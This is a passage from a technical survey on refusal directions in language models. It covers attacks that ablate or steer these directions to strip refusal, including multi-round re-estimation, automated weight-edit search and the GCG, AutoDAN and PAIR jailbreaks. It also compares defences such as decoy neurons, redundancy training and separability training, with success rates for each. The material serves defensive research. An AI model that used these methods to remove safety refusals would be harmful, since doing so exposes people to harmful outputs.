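Both models have several directions that can each trigger refusals, so they look fairly similar by the test of sufficiency. But the control model answers more harmful requests as more directions are removed, and it answers nearly all of them once all ten are gone. A researcher who only added directions might have expected both models to withstand ablation. Adding directions also could not detect redundancy in the threshold example.

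On Gemma-2 2B, removing the whole list of directions during training also led to about a fifth as many successful jailbreaks as removing only the latest direction. Accuracy and over-refusal were similar.

The 1% figure should be read with caution because the test closely resembles the training. In its last round, the fully trained model was trained to refuse with exactly these ten directions removed, and the control never was. The result still shows redundancy in the sense that refusal survives the loss of directions that can cause it, and it holds for new prompts. But it doesn't show that the ten directions can substitute for one another. Testing that would require removing nine and checking whether the tenth is enough to maintain refusal, and even then the result would be hard to interpret because this model still refuses with all ten removed.

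### What carries refusal after ten rounds?

Ten rounds of the method don't seem to give refusal ten dimensions. Coalson and Hong computed the average cosine between each direction and the activations of Llama-3 8B on harmful prompts, after removing any overlap with earlier directions. For r₁ to r₅ the cosine was 0.07 to 0.08, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless prompts. For r₆ to r₁₀ it was about zero.

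Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds made the model encode refusal in a non-linear way, which a search for single directions cannot capture. For example, half of all harmful prompts might shift the activation by +3 along some direction and the other half by −3, while a later layer responds to the square of the activation's component along that direction. The average shift would be zero, so the difference in means would miss the direction, but the model could still use it to recognise every harmful prompt. Removing the direction would still destroy the signal in this simple case, but more complicated mechanisms could combine many directions, so that no small set of them is essential.

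The training procedure may provide a simpler explanation. Once a direction is on the list, every later training step on harmful prompts removes it, so nothing rewards the model for continuing to use it. A direction that mattered in round seven may therefore have mattered less by round ten. The early directions may have lasted because the original model already relied on them. The later rounds may also have had little left to add. On Gemma-2 2B, the jailbreak success rate fell until round seven, with most of the improvement coming by round five.

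An appendix to the paper suggests that the later directions may do slightly more than they first appeared to. Eight of the ten directions in Llama-3 8B were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, so these include at least three of r₆ to r₁₀. The same was true of eight directions in Gemma-2 2B and seven in Gemma-2 9B. However, a statistically significant difference can be tiny, and only four to six directions per model noticeably reduced compliance when added.

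In the trained Llama-3 8B, ablating all ten listed directions let through 1% of harmful requests, but ablating one new direction, found by gradient search in the finished model, let through 17%. So refusal in this model depends partly on something outside the list, and a single direction captures some of it. This is evidence against a purely non-linear explanation. The redundancy is also incomplete, because an attacker who searches the finished model does better than one who knows all ten directions from training. In the other three models, ablating one new direction let through at most 1.5% of harmful requests.

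Several directions are apparently harder for jailbreak prompts to suppress at once. On Llama-3 8B, GCG reduced the activity of r₁ to r₅ by only 10% to 15%. AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks from handwritten templates, and PAIR reduced the activity of r₁ and r₂ by 53% to 58% and that of the next three by 25% to 45%. Coalson and Hong conclude that the remaining directions keep refusal working. The measurements are consistent with this conclusion, but they are correlations, and AutoDAN never succeeded on this model even before the training.

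Coalson and Hong report no stable rank or participation ratio for their models, and they say they cannot fully explain why the method works. The control experiment is good evidence that a model can be deliberately trained to make its refusal redundant, but it is unknown whether the training does this by raising the number of linear dimensions. Coalson and Hong also tested only models that answer without written reasoning, and note that reasoning models may refuse by different mechanisms.

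### Removing neurons instead of directions

If refusal has become redundant, it should also be harder to remove in other ways. Coalson and Hong tested this with "safety neurons", which matter for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones. Earlier studies had found that setting as few as 0.2% to 3% of such neurons to zero could almost eliminate refusal. Coalson and Hong measured importance by multiplying the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. They tried many cut-offs for importance and recorded the attack success rate and the accuracy on general tests at each.

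In three of the four original models, removing safety neurons made at least 85% of attacks succeed while accuracy fell by less than 8%. The trained models lost about 19% of their accuracy before attacks first succeeded that often. Llama-3 8B was the most robust of the original models, with 88% of attacks succeeding after a 13% loss of accuracy. In its trained version, attack success reached only 78%, after a loss of nearly 25%.

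These success rates come from keyword matching, which counts gibberish as compliance. They probably make the trained models look weaker than they are, because the models were badly damaged by the time the attack worked. Refusal in these models evidently uses more neurons or shares more of them with other abilities, and the same may be true of the models trained on longer refusals. Neither possibility implies more directions, because a single direction can draw on thousands of neurons. Coalson and Hong compared the trained models only with the originals, so the neuron results do not show whether removing only the latest direction would have worked as well as removing the whole list.

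## Attackers who remove several directions, and defences that spoil their estimate

In most of the tests so far, the attacker removes one direction. By the earlier bound, removing k directions can reduce the squared length of the refusal shifts by at most a fraction k/sr(M), where sr(M) is the stable rank. A stable rank of 3 therefore guarantees nothing against an attacker who removes three directions, and Labunets measured stable ranks of only about 1 to 3. A defender could try to raise the stable rank much further, or leave refusal as it is and make its direction hard to find.

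### A decoy for the difference in means

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, hide the direction without retraining the model. They edit a few neurons that have little influence on its output. Each edited neuron measures how far its input x lies along the refusal direction, a = r̂·x, and adds a vector to the residual stream along a decoy direction u at right angles to r̂:

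added vector = s · g(a) · u,  where g(a) = βa² / (1 + e^(−βa))

Here s and β are positive constants. g(a) is close to βa² when a is large and positive, and close to zero when a is very negative. With β = 1, g is about 8.6 at a = 3 and 0.27 at a = −1. Harmful prompts therefore shift the activation a long way along u, while harmless ones hardly shift it. An attacker who computes the difference in means gets a direction that is mostly decoy.

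Muhamed and colleagues choose u by simulating the attack and adjusting u until ablating the estimated direction hardly changes the model's predictions. Other terms in the objective keep the model refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The optimisation takes about two minutes on one graphics processor for each choice of the constants.

In Llama-3 8B, ablating each layer's own difference in means succeeded 85.1% of the time before the edit and 1.8% after it. Compliance with harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell from 94.8% to 91.6%. The attack's success rate after the edit was also below 10% in five other model families. With decoys in random directions, the attack still succeeded 72.3% of the time in Llama-3.

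Giving the attacker more data didn't help. As the number of prompts in each group rose from 32 to 1,024, the success rate stayed between 6% and 12% with no clear trend. The decoy causes a systematic error in the estimate, which averaging over more prompts can't remove.

### The overlap bound

Muhamed and colleagues also prove a limit on how much of the refusal subspace an attack can hit. Suppose the attacker collects differences between harmful and harmless activations as the columns of a matrix C, then removes its k strongest singular directions. Let Π project onto the subspace that controls refusal. Then

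overlap ≤ ‖ΠC‖ / σ_k(C)

The overlap is 0 if every removed direction is at right angles to the refusal subspace, and 1 if the two subspaces share a direction. The numerator ‖ΠC‖ is the strength of the refusal signal in the contrast, measured by its largest singular value. The denominator σ_k(C) is the strength of the weakest direction the attacker removes.

The proof uses the singular directions q₁ to q_k, which satisfy Cv_j = σ_j q_j, where the v_j are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. Any unit vector q in the removed subspace is a combination of the q_j, so it equals Cw for some w of length at most 1/σ_k. The part of q in the refusal subspace is ΠCw, so its length is at most ‖ΠC‖/σ_k.

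If the refusal signal has strength 3 and the strongest direction in the contrast has strength 30, an attacker who removes one direction has an overlap of at most 0.1. If the second direction has strength 4, the limit for removing two directions is 0.75. If the second direction has strength 3, that limit is 1, so the bound no longer restricts the attacker.

A small overlap with the refusal direction doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. Suppose every harmful prompt shifts the activation by 3 along the refusal direction and 30 along the decoy. The combined direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with the refusal direction, but ablating it deletes the whole shift, including the refusal part. The decoy helps only if the refusal signal also appears without it. This can happen when ablation at an early layer deletes the decoy and a later layer then writes more refusal signal. If the later layer writes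 3 along the refusal direction alone, ablating the same combined direction leaves 2.97 along the refusal direction.

The experiments fit this account. Muhamed and colleagues tried a linear edit that writes the decoy in fixed proportion to the refusal signal, and the attack still succeeded 92% of the time, which they attribute to the attacker recovering the new contrast from the edited model. In Qwen3-8B, one version of the attack succeeded 80% of the time when the decoys were in the layers that control refusal and 35% of the time when they came before those layers.

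### Strength against rank

To mislead an attacker who removes k directions, the defender needs k strong decoys. Let A be the matrix of decoy contributions, with one row for each decoy direction and one column for each contrast. Suppose the sum of its squared singular values, which Muhamed and colleagues call its energy, can be at most B². Because σ_k is the smallest of the first k singular values,

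k σ_k² ≤ σ₁² + … + σ_k² ≤ B²,  so  σ_k ≤ B/√k

The k-th decoy reaches this limit only when the defender divides the energy equally among k directions, so protecting against more directions weakens the strongest decoy.

For decoys at right angles to refusal, a second version of the bound shows the cost. If everything else in the contrast has strength ρ, and the refusal part of it has strength ρ_R, then

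overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ_k(A) − ρ)

provided that σ_k(A) is larger than ρ. Take B = 30 and ρ = ρ_R = 3. With the energy divided equally, the limit on the overlap is 0.11 for one direction, 0.25 for four and 0.67 for sixteen. At 25 directions it reaches 1.

Adding more directions for the neurons to write to isn't enough. If all the neurons respond to the same number a, their contributions rise and fall together, and A still has rank 1, as in model A of the five-axis example. Muhamed and colleagues therefore divided the neurons into groups, each measuring the activation along a slightly different direction. They tested these versions on Llama-3 8B by removing the strongest singular directions of the contrast. The table gives the attack success rates.

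| Directions removed | 1 decoy group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 8 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| 16 | 5% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Going from one group to four weakened protection against the removal of one direction (attack success rose from 10% to 27%) and improved it against the removal of sixteen (5% to 2%). Both changes match the prediction, but the second is only three percentage points, and the version with eight groups breaks the pattern. With one group, removing two directions also worked less often than removing one, although a single decoy should protect best against the removal of one. Removing more directions may have damaged the replies so much that the judge no longer counted them as harmful.

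The decoys were also far from the equal division that the theory recommends. With four groups, the largest singular value of A was 82.6 and the next was 5.59, which gives a stable rank of about 1.005. With a single neuron, the largest was 158.8, so the total energy also differed between the two setups. Four groups may have protected less simply because the main decoy was weaker.

Another appendix gives much worse results for a version in which the neurons measure the activation exactly along the refusal direction. The attack's success rate was 4% when the attacker removed one direction, 16% with two, 29% with eight, 39% with sixteen and 79% with thirty-two, compared with 80% for the undefended model. The reported success rate for removing sixteen directions therefore ranges from 2% to 39% across settings. The difference between the two versions with a single decoy signal (5% and 39%) is much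 larger than any effect of adding groups.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried to spread refusal itself across eight random directions, which would have directly tested whether a higher rank protects it. The edit did poorly in early tests, and they dropped it before measuring how well it withstood attack.

### Re-estimating after each removal

An attacker can also remove the decoy, estimate a new direction from what remains, and repeat. Muhamed and colleagues tested this for up to eight rounds on Llama-3 8B. In each round they recomputed every layer's difference in means with the earlier directions removed, kept only the part orthogonal to those directions, and then removed all the directions found so far.

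They compared their method with ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is ablated, and with Circuit Breakers and RepBend. The last two train a model so that harmful prompts no longer produce their usual activations. The conversation scores in the table are out of 10.

| Defence | Success after round 1 | Highest success | Round of the highest | Conversation score before attack | Score in that round |
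|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 1 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| RepBend | 4% | 58% | 7 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| ReFAT | 3% | 60% | 7 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| Decoys, eight groups | 0% | 65% | 5 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 75% | 3 | 7.7 | 7.1 |

Security depends on the attack's highest success rate across the rounds, because an attacker can stop after any of them. By that measure, defences that looked almost perfect after one round are not much better than no defence. The success rate against a differently tuned version of the decoys also reached 75%, though that version's conversation score had fallen to 3.0 by then. All eight rounds took less than 20 minutes.

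The remaining protection comes mostly from the damage that the attack does to the model. The attack lowered conversation quality by only about 0.6 points with Circuit Breakers and by about 1.5 points with decoys. ReFAT's quality score had already fallen to 2.5 after the first round, so the 3% attack success rate at that point may be due as much to broken replies as to refusals.

The number of rounds is a poor estimate of the removal rank. In the undefended model, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 34% by round four, then rose to 69% in round six, so removing more directions can make an attack less successful. If an attack succeeds in round five, removing five directions per layer is enough, but removing one or two better directions might also have been enough.

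Muhamed and colleagues also ran a program that searches for an effective weight edit. They describe the edit as removing one direction from each matrix it changes, but the program can vary the direction and the strength. It succeeded 88.7% of the time on the undefended model, 85.3% after ReFAT and 82.3% after latent adversarial training. Ordinary ablation had succeeded only 4.4% and 6.8% of the time on those two defended models. The program's results are the best of many attempts, which favours the attacker, but they suggest that neither defence forced the attacker to remove several directions. The program succeeded only 18.0% of the time against the decoys and 1.3% against RepBend.

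### Making harmful and harmless prompts overlap

Brugere and colleagues try to remove the difference that the attacker measures. They train the model so that harmful and harmless activations overlap along the difference in means. Let p be the component of an activation along this direction. At each layer, their measure of separability is

d = (average p of harmful prompts − average p of harmless prompts)² / (variance of p for harmful prompts + variance of p for harmless prompts)

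In the toy example from the beginning, the harmful prompts had components of 7.8 and 5.0, and the harmless ones had 1.2 and 1.6. The averages are 6.4 and 1.4 and the variances are 1.96 and 0.04, so d = (6.4 − 1.4)² / (1.96 + 0.04) = 12.5. Shrinking all the activations would not change d, because the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor. To lower d, the model has to bring the averages closer together or make each group more varied.

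A model could easily make d small by losing the ability to refuse, so the training objective has three other terms. They train the model to preserve its existing refusals, preserve its answers to harmless prompts, and refuse even after the first words of a compliant reply. At each step, the method recomputes the direction and selects the prompts that are easiest to separate. Training changes only a small set of added weights.

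Brugere and colleagues checked the effect on Llama-3.2-1B using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt lies further along a direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC along the difference in means fell from 0.997 to 0.488. Over the standard length of training, the gap between the two groups' averages nearly closed, and the spread within each group more than tripled.

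A direction that reliably identifies harmful prompts can be a poor one to attack. The two groups of prompts remained almost perfectly separable (AUC 0.999) along another direction, which accounts for how much the activations vary in each dimension. Ablating this direction in the defended model gave an average harm score of only 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even in the undefended model, ablating it gave a lower score than ablating the difference in means (0.395 against 0.540), although this direction separated the prompts slightly better. It already separated them at the first layer of the undefended model, so it probably tracks their content more than the decision to refuse.

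### Seven defences, five attacks, eight models

Brugere and colleagues compared their method with six others on eight chat models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, using five attacks. The first ablates the difference in means, and the second also adjusts for the average harmless activation. The third, a multi-direction attack, groups similar harmful activations and removes a direction for each group. The fourth searches automatically over weight edits, and the fifth forces the model to begin its response compliantly. The researchers trained each defence three times and repeated most of the attacks with different samples of prompts.

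Their main score is

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of knowledge retained

Coherence is the share of replies that are well formed, and directness is the share that address the question. Taking the minimum prevents a low rate of over-refusal from offsetting broken replies. The table gives averages over the eight models, or seven for refusal aliases.

| Defence | Average harm | Composite, average attack | Composite, worst attack |
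|---|---|---|---|
| Brugere and colleagues' method | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| Abliteration-resistant tuning | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) introduces abliteration-resistant tuning. During training, this method simulates an ablation at the layer where ablation most increases the likelihood of harmful answers, then adjusts the weights to make those answers less likely. On Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the difference in means produced a harm score of 0.801 without a defence and 0.160 with this one, but the automated search still reached 0.598 against it. The protection seems closely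 tied to the attack simulated in training. The comparison may be slightly unfair because the method's developers meant it to supplement other safeguards, and Brugere and colleagues tested it alone.

Brugere and colleagues' method has a large lead over the other defences, even without the forced-openings attack, which it specifically trains against. With that attack excluded, its composite score is 0.789, compared with 0.540 for the next best defence. Brugere and colleagues designed the score themselves, but their method also has the lowest average harm.

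Lower separability explains only part of the gain. On Qwen2.5-7B, the composite was 0.471 without a defence and 0.878 with the full method. A reduced version, with no separability term and randomly selected prompts, reached 0.692. Just over half of the improvement therefore came from the terms that train the model to keep refusing and answering as before. Separability mattered more against ablation of the difference in means, where the harm score was 0.801 without a defence, 0.430 with the reduced version and 0.052 with the full method.

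In undefended models, removing more directions does not always make an attack stronger. On Qwen2.5-7B, the multi-direction attack had a harm score of 0.197, against 0.801 for removing the difference in means. It was also weaker on Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B, but stronger on the other five models. Its directions come from groups of similar harmful prompts, so some may reflect the prompts' topic instead of refusal. Removing those directions could damage the replies without making the model comply.

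The multi-direction attack, however, was the most harmful attack against Brugere and colleagues' method on four of the eight models. The average harm was low (0.113), but the result fits the method's design, which reduces separability along the overall difference in means and doesn't directly affect local directions.

The attacker can also estimate the direction at a different token position. In Llama-3.2-1B, choosing the best of the last five positions raised the worst harm score to 0.328, still below the undefended model's 0.795. Training on all five positions reduced the worst score to 0.133.

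*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) introduces refusal aliases, a defence that edits the weights so that layers write faint random vectors in place of the refusal signal, and later layers interpret them. Truong argues that refusal is vulnerable because its direction is easy to extract. The defence raised the refusal score after ablation from 5.7 to 7.8 in Llama-3 8B and from −16.0 to −1.3 in Gemma-2 9B. Gemma's score was still negative, which means that ablation still partly worked, and the defence also reduced Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 56% to 34%. Truong tested only one attack. In the larger comparison, the method kept harm low, but often by making the model incoherent, so its composite score is the lowest in the table.

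### Two verdicts on ReFAT

ReFAT looks strong in one benchmark and worse than no defence in the other. Muhamed and colleagues found that ablation succeeded only 4.4% of the time on Llama-3 8B trained with ReFAT. Brugere and colleagues gave ReFAT a composite score of 0.391, compared with 0.469 for undefended models, and it scored below the undefended model in five of eight cases.

A likely reason is that the two groups tested different models trained in different ways. For Llama-3, Muhamed and colleagues used a model that others had trained and released, which complied with only 60.4% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Brugere and colleagues found no public code for ReFAT, so they wrote their own version and applied it to models they chose. The resulting models rarely refused harmless prompts, which suggests that the training had a weaker effect on refusal. In Phi-4, it raised harm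 under ablation from 0.097 to 0.819.

The two studies agree more closely where their tests overlap. Both applied ReFAT to Mistral-7B and found a modest benefit against ablation. The attack success rate fell from 86.3% to 57.6% in one study, and the harm score fell from 0.720 to 0.588 in the other. Both also found that ReFAT gives little protection against the automated search. Their overall conclusions differ mostly because ReFAT's results vary greatly with the model and the implementation, as Xie and colleagues had already found.

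### Rank or difficulty of estimation?

A defence can withstand ablation because no single direction carries enough of the refusal signal, or because the attacker fails to find a direction that does. The second kind of protection lasts only until the attacker finds a better direction, as with the versions of Llama 2.

Decoys can protect a model by spoiling the attacker's estimate, without any increase in rank. The decoy contributions in the single-neuron version had singular values of 158.8 and 0.17, so their stable rank was almost exactly 1. If they dominate the contrast, the stable rank of M is also close to 1, and ablating one direction removes nearly all of the squared length. Most of what it removes is decoy, so the model still refuses. Judging by stable rank, one would expect this model to be very vulnerable to ablation, but on Llama-3 the attack succeeded only 1.8% of the time.

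Some undefended models may also appear to have redundant refusal directions because the directions are hard to estimate. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, removing one direction did not end refusal in Qwen3-8B, and removing five did not end it in Qwen3-14B. But when Muhamed and colleagues ablated each layer's own difference in means in Qwen3-8B, the model complied with 90.7% of harmful requests. Brugere and colleagues ablated one difference in means in Qwen3-14B and measured a harm score of 0.647. The studies differ in their prompts, judges and methods of removal, and using a separate direction at each layer may remove many directions in total. Still, these results weaken the case that refusal in the Qwen3 models depends on unusually many directions.

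The number of layers that carry refusal is no better a predictor. Muhamed and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and counted the layers where this reduced refusal by more than ten percentage points. They found 42 such layers out of 48 in Yi-1.5-9B, but only 6 out of 40 in GLM-4-9B. Yet ablation at every layer succeeded about equally often on the two models (84.9% and 87.0%). The counts are rough because they used only 16 prompts per model, but the difference between them is very large.

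Difficulty of estimation doesn't fully explain resistance to attack. Coalson and Hong's control experiment is better evidence for redundancy, because they removed directions that their search had already found. RepBend also withstood both the automated search and several rounds of re-estimation before it failed. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training can spread refusal across many parameters, which makes it harder to isolate than a small weight edit. They did not measure the rank of RepBend's refusal, so it is unclear whether refusal spread this way also uses more directions in activation space.

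Refusals under Brugere and colleagues' defence may depend on several directions, on a non-linear signal, or on one direction that the difference in means misses. A gradient search for the most damaging direction in the defended model would help distinguish these possibilities, but they did not test this attack. If attacking one direction removed most refusals, the defence would have been hiding that direction; otherwise, redundancy would be more likely.

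Truong notes that a developer has to hide the refusal direction before releasing the model, because an attacker who already has the original weights can abliterate those instead. Real redundancy would also have to be added before release, but it would still protect refusal after an attacker has found one of its directions.

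## Steering: dimension against separability

Ablation can remove only an activation's existing component along a direction, but steering can shift the activation along that direction by any amount. In the threshold example, ablating one of the five directions lowers the total from 10 to 8, so the model with a threshold of 3 still refuses. Steering by −8 along the same direction lowers the total to 2, so the model complies. The redundancy that protects against ablation therefore doesn't protect against steering if later layers add up the components. It would help only if they checked each direction separately.

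Researchers have looked for what does predict the effect of steering across dozens of behaviours, most of which have nothing to do with refusal.

### Steerability as a slope

Most of these studies use multiple-choice questions with one answer that shows the behaviour, y⁺, and one that doesn't, y⁻. A question about short-sightedness, for example, offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The researchers run the model on each question followed by each answer and record the activations. The steering vector μ is the average difference between the two. They then add λμ while the model answers new questions, and measure its preference:

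m = score(y⁺) − score(y⁻)

The score is the number the model gives a token before it computes probabilities. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits the average preference m against the strength λ. If the average preference is −2 at λ = −1, 0.5 at λ = 0 and 3 at λ = 1, the steerability is 2.5.

High steerability does not by itself make a model vulnerable. A steep slope helps a developer steer towards safety as much as it helps an attacker steer away from it. A model with a steep slope can still refuse if it starts far enough above the threshold.

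The slope also depends on the length of μ, which these studies do not scale to one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that the lengths vary across behaviours and layers, so λ = 1 adds a longer vector for some behaviours than for others.

### Intrinsic dimension is a weak predictor

Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability in six chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 38 data sets: 26 about personality and attitudes, 5 about true and false statements, and 7 about safety. They computed the steering vector and the geometric measures from half of each data set, and the slope from the other half. Each combination of data set and layer gave one data point.

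They estimated intrinsic dimension from the differences between paired activations, using the two-nearest-neighbour method. They compared it with several measures of separability, including a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

Here Tr Σ⁺ and Tr Σ⁻ are the variances of the two groups of activations, summed over all coordinates. In the toy example with two harmful and two harmless prompts, ‖μ‖² is 25 and each group has a total variance of 2, so the ratio is 25/4 = 6.25. Brugere and colleagues reduce a different measure, the separability d, as a defence. For the same prompts, d was 12.5 because it includes only the variance along the difference in means.

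Directional agreement is the average cosine between μ and the individual differences. Manifold capacity is higher when the two groups stay separable after a random projection into fewer dimensions. The table gives Pearson correlations with steerability, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none.

| Measure | Range over the six models | All models, controlling for data set | All models, controlling for layer |
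|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Across all the models together, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variance. Intrinsic dimension accounts for at most 15% in any one model. Its correlation with steerability almost disappears within the same layer, so it seems mostly to reflect differences between layers.

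The sign of the correlation also depends on the kind of behaviour. The correlation ranged from −0.29 to −0.07 for the personality data sets, from 0.19 to 0.55 for truthfulness and from 0.40 to 0.62 for safety. So on the safety data sets, a higher dimension went with easier steering. But these figures don't control for layer, and the safety questions test whether a model picks the safe answer about matters such as health or privacy, not whether it refuses.

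Intrinsic dimension might do badly because the two-nearest-neighbour method uses only the distances between points. Adding the same vector to every difference leaves those distances unchanged, but the steering vector consists of this shared shift.

The signal-to-noise ratio correlates with steerability partly because a longer μ raises both the ratio and the slope. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore correlated the ratio's numerator and denominator separately with steerability on the personality data sets. The full ratio predicted steerability better than either part in every model except Qwen3-4B, so the length of μ alone doesn't explain the result.

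### Recovering a known direction

Nobody knows the true direction of a behaviour in a real model. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore built artificial activations in which they did know it:

x = αv₀ + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + …

The vector v₀ is the target direction, and the others are background features, of which 20 to 120 were active at a time. The average of α differed by 0.2 to 1.8 between the two groups. Each of the 6,000 runs sampled 400 pairs, computed μ, and measured how well μ recovered the target by the cosine π between μ and v₀.

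The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with π, but a correlation of only −0.33 with the number of active features and almost none with how much the features overlapped. Intrinsic dimension had a correlation of −0.42 with π, but this disappeared among runs with the same arrangement of features. Bhattarai and Alhanai conclude that the signal-to-noise ratio predicts steerability because it reflects how close the steering vector is to the true direction.

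A short calculation suggests that the artificial data could hardly have given another result. With n independent pairs, the error in μ has an expected squared length of (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)/n. If the background noise is almost at right angles to v₀, then

π² ≈ 1 / (1 + 1/(n × SNR))

where SNR is the ratio for the true difference. With 400 pairs, a ratio of 0.01 gives π ≈ 0.89, and a ratio of 0.001 gives π ≈ 0.53.

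Sampling error of this kind seems too small to explain most failures in real models. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. For most behaviours, the vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector computed from 500, partly because the 500 pairs included the 150. Some behaviours still hardly responded to steering. Their vectors may be wrong in a way that more data can't correct, or there may be no single direction to recover.

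### Directional agreement limits stable rank

Braun found that behaviours with higher directional agreement had steeper slopes and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. About a third of all answers moved the wrong way, with rates from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. The wrong-way answers are useful evidence because making a vector longer doesn't usually change which way it pushes. Separability along the difference in means also predicted both the slope and the share of wrong-way answers.

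Directional agreement is closely related to stable rank. Let the differences Δ₁ to Δ_n be the rows of a matrix D, and let u = μ/‖μ‖. No direction can have a larger sum of squared components than σ₁², so

σ₁² ≥ Σ(Δᵢ·u)² ≥ n‖μ‖²

The second step holds because an average of squares is at least the square of the average, and the average of Δᵢ·u is ‖μ‖. Dividing the total squared length by σ₁² gives

sr(D) = Σ‖Δᵢ‖² / σ₁² ≤ (average of ‖Δᵢ‖²) / ‖μ‖²

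If all the differences have the same length L, their average cosine with μ is c = ‖μ‖/L, and the bound becomes sr(D) ≤ 1/c², so the stable rank must be low when c is high.

In Braun's data, the differences were typically about twice as long as μ for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The lengths varied little within a data set, so the average cosine was roughly 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least. The upper limit on stable rank is therefore about 4 for the most steerable and above 16 for the least, though the actual stable ranks could be much lower.

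A high signal-to-noise ratio also keeps the stable rank, sr(D), close to 1. If the two groups vary independently, the average of ‖Δᵢ‖² is ‖μ‖² + Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻, so sr(D) ≤ 1 + 1/SNR. Paired answers share a question, which usually cancels some of the variation and lowers the stable rank further.

A low stable rank is necessary for strong agreement but doesn't guarantee it. If half the differences are v and the other half are −v, the stable rank is 1, but μ is zero and so gives no direction to steer along.

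Stable rank may predict steering where intrinsic dimension fails, because it is computed without centring and so includes the shared shift that intrinsic dimension ignores. But neither Bhattarai and Alhanai nor Braun computed stable rank, so its correlation with steerability is unknown.

The same inequality links steering to ablation. Removing u deletes at least c² of the squared length of the differences, which is at least a quarter when the average cosine c is 0.5. Strong agreement between the differences therefore gives an attacker a good steering vector and guarantees that ablation removes part of the signal. How much of the behaviour is lost still depends on the threshold.

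This evidence is all correlational, and one of Braun's results suggests that agreement may be more a symptom of steerability than a cause of it. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree more, but the resulting vectors steered no better overall, though the test favoured the original kind of prompt because every test question used its format. Vectors from different kinds of prompt tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, even though the cosines between them were as low as 0.07. A developer who made the differences less alike might therefore not make the behaviour any harder to steer.

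There is some evidence that one vector can be too few for steering. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) reports that adding a single mean-difference vector improved robot-control models less than a multi-dimensional method did. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the number of directions may not fully explain the gap.

### Present in the activations but out of reach

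Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested whether a concept can be decoded from an activation using the model's own output step, which normally turns the last layer's activation into scores for the next token. Billa applied this step to earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens. A concept's linear accessibility at a layer is the share of cases in which the correct token scored highest.

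Billa then steered towards a chosen answer and measured how much its probability rose. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the rank correlation between the highest accessibility and the largest rise ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

Some of this correlation comes from concepts with no accessibility and no steering effect. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, though it was 0.84 to 0.93 in three other models. Accessibility also predicts steering poorly when there is little room to improve. Gender had an accessibility of 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only about 0.01, because it was already about 0.4.

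Sometimes a concept is present in the activations but the output step can't decode it. For each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, Billa trained a small neural network to adjust the activations before the output step. By layer 11, this recovered the right token for more than half of the prompts in three of five kinds of task (sequences, geography and arithmetic). Without the adjustment, the output step recovered none in any layer up to the fifteenth, and steering at the middle of the model had little or no effect. Billa attributes this to the model holding the answer there in a non-linear form, which a difference in means can't capture.

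But the form may be linear. A simple linear classifier was over 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering failed. Successful steering seems to depend on whether the steering direction lines up with something the model uses to choose its words. Braun likewise found directions that completely separated the two groups for behaviours that steered badly. Complete separation is weak evidence of a usable direction, because some direction can almost always separate 1,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

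Linear accessibility requires a single correct next token, so it is hard to apply to refusal. Steering for refusal also works in the middle layers, long before the output. In Llama-3.2-1B, Billa measured separability instead, which was 0.988 at the middle layer, where steering succeeded. Later layers evidently turn the steering direction into the words of a refusal.

### Free text is harder to predict

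An attacker wants a full reply, which multiple-choice tests don't measure. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in free text, from personality traits to impersonations of Marie Curie. The separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation (−0.045) with how strongly the replies showed the behaviour.

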